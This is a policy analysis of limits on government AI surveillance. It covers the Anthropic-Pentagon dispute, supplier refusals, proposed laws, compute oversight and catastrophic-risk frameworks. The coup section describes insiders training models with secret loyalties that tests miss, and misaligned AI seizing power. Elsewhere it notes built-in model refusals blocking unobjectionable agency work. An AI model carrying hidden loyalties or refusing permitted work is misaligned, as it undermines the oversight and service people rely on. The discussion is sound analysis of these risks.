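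The final text may also make supplier restrictions harder to enforce. It defines a new category, "Government Usage Context", for records that reveal how the government works or its non-public activities. The government has good reasons to protect these records, since a foreign spy could learn what an agency is investigating from a list of its questions. But a supplier would need the same records to find out whether the agency was profiling protesters. Stricter limits on access would therefore make a surveillance ban depend more on the agency's honesty.

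### Who should decide what is allowed?

The democratic argument for the government is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elects the managers who write a supplier's usage policy. Katsas wrote that the president and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). If suppliers could refuse lawful uses, companies with quite different values could do so too. A supplier that opposed taxes, for example, could forbid the tax authority to use its model to find evaders.

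The possibility of refusal also creates a practical problem, because armed forces plan around their tools. An officer who cannot be sure whether a model will refuse an order, or whether its maker will object, may be better off without it. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. In Thayer's view, a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but a supplier of something essential should not keep control over lawful military uses.

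The argument for letting suppliers refuse is strongest where the law has not kept up with the technology. If AI makes purchased location and browsing records easy to analyse before Congress acts, "lawful" use includes a kind of mass surveillance that no legislature considered. The surveillance would probably also be secret, so voters and courts could not correct it. The supplier is then one of the few parties outside the government that might know enough to object. A refusal also withholds only one company's help and does not stop the government from acting.

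That last point strengthens the supplier's case but also weakens it, because the government can switch to another company. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and the Pentagon reached its agreement with OpenAI within about a day of breaking with Anthropic. The Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to remove Claude. A business partner of Anthropic with a multi-million-dollar contract moved its work for the US Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. For sorting messages or matching records, an agency could also run an open-weight model on its own computers without needing a supplier's permission.

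The strength of both sides' arguments depends on how easily the military can replace Claude. If it has many alternatives, Anthropic did not have the "veto power" over the military that Hegseth claimed it had, but its refusal also protected few people. If Claude is hard to replace, the refusal can prevent some surveillance, but the complaint about unelected executives becomes more serious.

A supplier's bargaining power depends on how far ahead its product is. In April 2026, while the government was defending the designation in court, the press reported that the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos, a new model that Anthropic had offered for defensive cybersecurity. A government that needs a model badly enough may accept terms it would reject from an ordinary vendor, but the supplier's advantage may last only until a competitor catches up.

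Suppliers would have more power if they acted together. Employees of OpenAI and Google, in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's limit on mass domestic surveillance. If all the leading American companies wrote a ban on such surveillance into their contracts, the Pentagon would have to accept it, use weaker models or build its own. A shared ban would protect Americans better than one company's refusal, but it would also come closest to the private veto the government objects to.

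### Putting the limits into law

Legislation would answer the democratic objection, because elected politicians would set the limit. It would also bind the government regardless of supplier. The stalled Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would cover purchased data, the central case, and the proposed federal moratorium would cover facial recognition.

The annual defence bill for 2027 is an obvious place to put limits on the Pentagon, because Congress passes one every year and can attach conditions to military spending. But supporters of Section 702 hoped to use the same bill to extend that surveillance power without the warrant requirement reformers want. The bill could therefore expand what surveillance is lawful, and so expand what an "all lawful uses" contract permits.

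OpenAI's clause is a good starting point for a statute because the Pentagon has already accepted it. Congress could keep the reference to purchased information and add data from other agencies. It would need to replace "intentionally" with a rule for Americans' data found in a search aimed at somebody else, such as one requiring a court order before an analyst looks further into a particular American. It would also have to specify whether searching data the government already holds counts as surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act defines electronic surveillance mainly by how an agency acquires information, so a ban that used its definition could miss the analysis that AI has made easy.

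A statute would be slower to change than a contract, which is mostly an advantage for people under surveillance, but it could also be too rigid. The military has legitimate reasons to analyse some data about Americans, for example to vet staff for security clearances or look for intruders in its own networks. Lawmakers could write exceptions for such work, but they would have to keep them narrow.

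### Purchasing terms and refusals against the five questions

OMB's memoranda restrict how civilian agencies introduce high-impact AI, and suppliers' terms restrict what a customer may do with a particular model, but neither limits the data an agency may hold.

An agency can avoid the memoranda's requirements by getting a waiver or by running the work on a national security system. It can avoid a supplier's terms by switching suppliers, downloading an open-weight model or treating surveillance of Americans as incidental.

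Complying with the memoranda takes legitimate users time and paperwork. A supplier's refusal can harm them more if the whole contract fails, because the Pentagon then also loses the model for translation, planning and foreign intelligence. Refusals built into a model can also block work that nobody objects to, as the CDC found.

Agencies enforce OMB's rules on themselves. A supplier is independent of the agency but wants the agency's money and may not be able to see what the agency does. Since September, a supplier to the Pentagon also risks exclusion from military work if it insists on its terms, at least unless the full D.C. Circuit overturns the ruling.

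Nobody has shown that the memoranda or the refusals reduced the number of people under surveillance. Agencies could provide some evidence by publishing how many high-impact systems they dropped at the April 2026 deadline and how many they kept under waivers. For the military, OpenAI is better placed to produce evidence than Anthropic was because it could count the requests its safety software blocked as domestic surveillance, but the government would have to let it publish the number.

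## Overlap with the governance of catastrophic AI risk, 2019 to 2026

Some people who want to limit surveillance also fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Catastrophic risk governance means rules to stop people from using AI to kill large numbers of others, to keep AI systems under human control, and to prevent an irreversible seizure of power. These rules have much in common with limits on surveillance, because both are meant to stop anyone from using AI to gain unchecked power. The two aims conflict when preventing a catastrophe seems to require the state to watch people more closely.

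*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but civilisation can recover, and existential if humanity can never regain its potential. It classes authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people through AI surveillance as catastrophic, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential. Under these definitions, the severity of the risk from AI surveillance depends largely on whether it could make a regime permanent.

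### Could surveillance make a dictatorship permanent?

The economist Bryan Caplan argued that technology could help totalitarian regimes last in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks. In extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany within thirteen years, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thinks contact with freer countries demoralises the people who might inherit power. A regime could isolate its future leaders, but it would then fall behind its rivals.

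On this view, totalitarian rule could last far longer under a world government, which would have no rivals, or with technology that solved the problem of succession. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists better surveillance, behavioural engineering and longer lives for leaders as possible means. It adds that reliable lie detection could help a regime exclude anyone who did not truly believe in it. 80,000 Hours also points out that an AI system does not die and could enforce the same policies for millennia, which might make succession unnecessary.

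Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He also wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. 80,000 Hours considers the risk much lower because most long-lasting regimes would not be truly perpetual. Part of this disagreement is about definitions, because Caplan would count a regime that lasted a thousand years and then fell. Both estimates are guesses, since there has never been a world government to study.

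The argument works only if surveillance both weakens opposition and removes the other causes that bring dictators down. The evidence that it weakens opposition is fairly good. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, found that digital repression, which includes censorship and internet shutdowns as well as surveillance, lowered the risk of protest. Regimes that relied on it also used more torture and imprisonment, so it did not replace violence. But the association between digital repression and how long regimes lasted was small and statistically insignificant, and the data covered too short a period to show whether AI could add decades to a regime's life.

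Dictators also fall to insiders more often than to protest. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders had removed about two thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. A ruler can use surveillance on insiders too. Frantz and colleagues cite research that Chinese censors often leave up complaints about local corruption, which helps the leadership monitor its officials. However, a security chief who runs the surveillance system and knows every rival's secrets can become a threat to the ruler.

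Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, object that surveillance does not remove people's reasons for revolt. They report that public dissent in China over problems such as unpaid wages and seized land has kept rising despite cameras and censorship. Protests against pandemic lockdowns spread across the country in 2022 and ended with open criticism of the national leadership. Surveillance may even reduce the trust that a regime depends on.

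This is a good argument against total control but a weaker one against durability. A strike over wages rarely threatens a government, and protests can increase while remaining less common than they would be without surveillance. *AI-tocracy* found this effect in places where Chinese police had bought more facial recognition. Carrozza and colleagues expect governments that are only now becoming autocratic to gain the most, because they can buy ready-made systems that China took decades to build. If so, export controls and purchasing rules matter most before a government has consolidated its power.

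*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) objects, more speculatively, that autonomous AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. AI agents could break the law or spread sedition, and police cannot frighten them into confessing. But a government that controls the data centres could switch off many of these agents. Surveillance alone therefore seems unlikely to make a dictatorship permanent, though the danger is greater if AI also replaces the people the dictator depends on.

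### Coups with few accomplices

Rulers and plotters have always needed people to carry out their orders, and some may refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of soldiers and officials. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each has an independent 30% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If obedient AI systems replace eight of them, the chance rises to 0.7², or 49%.

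Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could demand AI systems that obey him personally, even against the law. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to have a secret loyalty that tests do not detect. A small group could also keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan a coup or hack its opponents.

The mechanism is plausible, but nobody can yet test its main premises. The AI systems would have to run weapons and offices with little human help, and armed forces would have to hand over that much control before legislators or rivals intervened. The systems would also have to obey the plotters. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out in a comment that plotters would have to trust their AI systems and could not easily use people to control them. A human coup could therefore make it easier for misaligned AI (systems with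 goals their makers did not intend) to take power for itself.

In these scenarios, surveillance matters most after the coup, when the new ruler needs to find the officers who might reverse it. Some of the proposed defences would also limit surveillance. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup and have outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, while governments would buy from several suppliers and let legislators see how officials use AI. These measures may be hard to carry out. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, a court counted a model's trained refusals as evidence that its maker was a security risk.

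### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) makes the most extreme argument on the other side, that surveillance might prevent a catastrophe. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

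The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, Bostrom says, states cannot reliably stop every individual, no institution can reliably stop every state, and people have very different motives. If even one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the punishment, deterrence fails. The materials in his example are everywhere, so governments could not withdraw them either. States would have to monitor everyone closely enough to stop an attack while it was being prepared.

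Bostrom describes a possible system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. If the AI detects suspicious activity, an official watches the feed and can question the wearer or send police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

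Monitoring still cost far more than that in 2025. If each image takes 1,000 tokens, a model priced at $1 per million tokens, as Claude Haiku 4.5 was, could examine one image a second for about $31,500 per person per year. For $140, it could examine one about every four minutes, which would be little use for catching a bomb-maker. However, a smaller, specialised model would be much cheaper and could discard most images before a larger one examined them.

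Errors are harder to avoid. If one person in a million is a plotter, there are about 8,000 plotters worldwide. A system that screened everyone once and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would accuse 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for each real plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter. He may be right about public opinion, but a government could use the same fear to imprison its opponents.

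Bostrom explicitly gives no overall judgement on whether to build the system. He acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion and make ordinary people more conformist. But a dangerous discovery might leave only days to react, which would be too little time to build the system. He therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused, while admitting that this could make oppression more likely. A future government could then switch on a complete surveillance system without having to persuade anyone to fund it.

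Bostrom's critics dispute both the danger and the remedy. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early draft, Hanson (2018) doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that worldwide surveillance would probably do more harm than good. Such a system would be very hard to control democratically, but leaving some countries out would make it less effective. Vaccines and protective equipment might also reduce the danger from an engineered disease without surveillance of laboratories or homes.

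Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to the argument's use of uncertain risks to justify emergency powers. A threat such as an approaching army eventually ends, but there will always be some risk that someone invents a terrible weapon. Hobson and Corry fear that a global security elite would pursue its own interests in the name of humanity.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that oppression helps to create the people Bostrom fears. (Ye Wenjie is a character in the novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after the Cultural Revolution destroys her family.) A novel is weak evidence about terrorists, but if total surveillance doubled the number of people willing to destroy a city, it would have to catch more than half of them to make the world safer. Ćirković would instead map possible technologies so that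 governments could steer research away from the most dangerous ones. This would affect far fewer people than total surveillance, though researchers may not recognise a dangerous technology until they have nearly built it.

### What computing oversight reveals

Training a frontier AI model takes tens of thousands of chips, so officials can look for dangerous projects by watching data centres instead of people. The methods vary widely in how much they intrude on privacy.

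A register of large computing clusters is the least intrusive option. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, about the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A register with that threshold would list a few companies and reveal almost nothing about individuals. It would also miss most surveillance, which needs far fewer chips.

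Checking the identity of cloud customers affects more people. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and collect their names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. The proposal covered ordinary rented servers as well as AI training, so the records could have included the address of an exiled newspaper that hid its location for safety. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had suggested a narrower scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), checking only customers who rent very large amounts of computing power.

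Tracking a chip's location can be fairly private if the chip reveals only roughly where it is. In one proposed method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This can show that a chip is not in Beijing without revealing which building it is in. But buyers have to trust that the chip reports nothing else. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip, and the company denied that its chips had back doors. A remote shutdown function would be far more dangerous than a location check, because a government could use it against a hospital or a newspaper that criticises it.

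Monitoring how people use models exposes the most about them, because it reaches the content of their conversations. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, reduces this exposure by having a model summarise conversations without identifying details and sort the summaries into groups. Staff see only groups above a minimum size. This works for finding common kinds of misuse, but a single person planning an attack would not form a group, and someone would have to open the original conversation to stop that person.

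| Measure | What it reveals | Who is most exposed | How to limit the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster register | Size, owner and site | Large AI companies | High reporting threshold |
| Cloud identity checks | Names, payments and internet addresses | Cloud customers, including dissidents | Checks only on very large rentals |
| Chip tracking | Location of equipment | Chip owners | Rough location only, no remote shutdown |
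| Use monitoring | Content of prompts | All users | Grouped summaries, short retention |

Inspectors could also verify a training run without seeing the model or its data. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip occasionally records a hash, a short code that is computed from the model's parameters but does not reveal them. The developer keeps a log of the training. An inspector later picks some chips, and the developer must then repeat parts of the training, on equipment both sides trust, to show that the recorded hashes match the log.

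Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of chips. If a forbidden project used a tenth of the chips in a data centre, a random sample of 44 chips would miss it about 1% of the time, since 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.01. Sampling people cannot solve Bostrom's problem, because a single unwatched person could carry out the attack.

Oversight of computing power protects privacy only while dangerous capabilities require large amounts of it. If a downloadable model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon on a laptop, inspecting data centres would no longer help, and governments would face pressure to monitor laptops. People who care about privacy therefore have a reason to support strict limits on releasing such models, even if they oppose limits on most open-weight models.

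### Why safety frameworks mostly leave surveillance out

The leading safety frameworks do not treat surveillance as a severe risk in its own right. In the EU, a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 helps makers of the most capable general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have their own framework. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The table lists the risks named in the 2025 versions.

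| Framework | Main severe risks | Treatment of surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Not one of the four; privacy and concentration of power are among other risks to consider |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | In usage policies |
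| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | In usage policies |
| Anthropic | Weapons of mass destruction; automated AI research | In usage policies |
| California's SB 53 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks or serious crimes by AI without human oversight; loss of control | Not a listed risk |

The definitions of harm explain much of this. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A system that watched an entire country for ten years might never meet either threshold, even if it deterred everyone from protesting.

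The omission also has a practical reason. Companies use these frameworks to decide whether a new model needs more protection before release, but agencies can already do much of their surveillance with older models, so delaying a new one would not stop that surveillance. Better models do make a large difference for some tasks, such as identifying the owners of anonymous accounts. For these tasks, companies could easily measure the danger by running the same test on each new model, and they could require stricter access controls if the success rate rose sharply.

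The drawback of leaving surveillance to usage policies is that a company can grant a customer an exception without changing its safety framework. A model can pass every test for weapons and cyberattacks and still go to an agency that uses it to search records of its country's citizens. The AI Act's bans fill part of this gap in Europe, but they do not cover national security.

### Amodei on surveillance and pacing

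Anthropic's Dario Amodei connected AI surveillance and social control to catastrophic AI risk in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026), and named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. He also called AI companies the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control data centres and can influence millions of users.

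Amodei wanted to deny advanced chips to China and let democracies use AI for defence, but not for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own people. He suggested new civil liberties laws, possibly a constitutional amendment, and thought the worst uses of AI surveillance should count as crimes against humanity. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought these remedies deserved more attention than the warnings. The remedies are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own exception for foreign intelligence, because reading the messages of millions of foreigners is also mass surveillance, and a rule against crimes against humanity would have to protect people whatever their nationality.

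In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions could respond. That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legislation that would require developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government would be able to block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

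These measures would give legislatures more time, which they could also use to pass limits on surveillance. But the measures all apply to developers, and none would stop an agency from using an approved model to analyse purchased location records.

The replies came from opposite directions. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to the January essay, mocked Amodei for relying on humanity's record of surviving at the last minute. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic could benefit if smaller competitors struggled to afford the assessments. That is a reason to apply the rules only to the largest developers, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary.

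### Who should be able to stop a model?

A government that can inspect AI companies and block their models could use the same powers to obtain surveillance tools. Inspectors might learn who a company's customers are and how its safeguards work. Officials could threaten to delay a company's next model unless it dropped a ban on domestic surveillance. The Pentagon put comparable pressure on Anthropic using only its purchasing powers. 80,000 Hours recognises that totalitarians could also take control of international institutions that monitor and enforce safety rules.

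Refusing to give the state any such powers would leave the decisions to unelected AI companies, which also have reasons to take risks. The more promising approach is to divide the powers and limit what each body may know. This matters most for military and security agencies, because Sania and colleagues found that centralised systems directed by these agencies often escaped formal oversight.

One safeguard is to require a court's approval before the government can block a model. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress under which officials would have to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). This would make it harder for officials to punish a company for political reasons. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. The word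 "imminent" could be a serious problem, because a model might be dangerous months before anyone can show exactly how it will cause harm. A better rule might allow a short emergency block and require a judge to review it within days.

Courts are a weak check when they hear only one side in secret. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2013 that the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012. The court was somewhat less deferential than this suggests, because judges also had the government change or withdraw applications. Still, a court that reviews AI decisions should hear from the company and from an independent lawyer who represents the public.

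A narrow mandate can prevent an inspection body from becoming another source of data for the police. The law could let inspectors check the size of a training run and the results of safety tests, but forbid them to read customers' prompts or pass customer lists to other agencies. It would need to rule out new "routine uses" of the kind that weaken the US Privacy Act. It would still need exceptions for emergencies, such as when inspectors find a customer designing a biological weapon.

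Laws could also require governments to publish how they use these powers. SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but a company's reports reveal little about misconduct by officials. An inspection agency could publish each year how many models it blocked, how often it requested customer data and how many of those requests came from police or intelligence services. The FBI's annual count of searches for Americans in Section 702 data shows that an agency can release such figures without revealing whom it is investigating.
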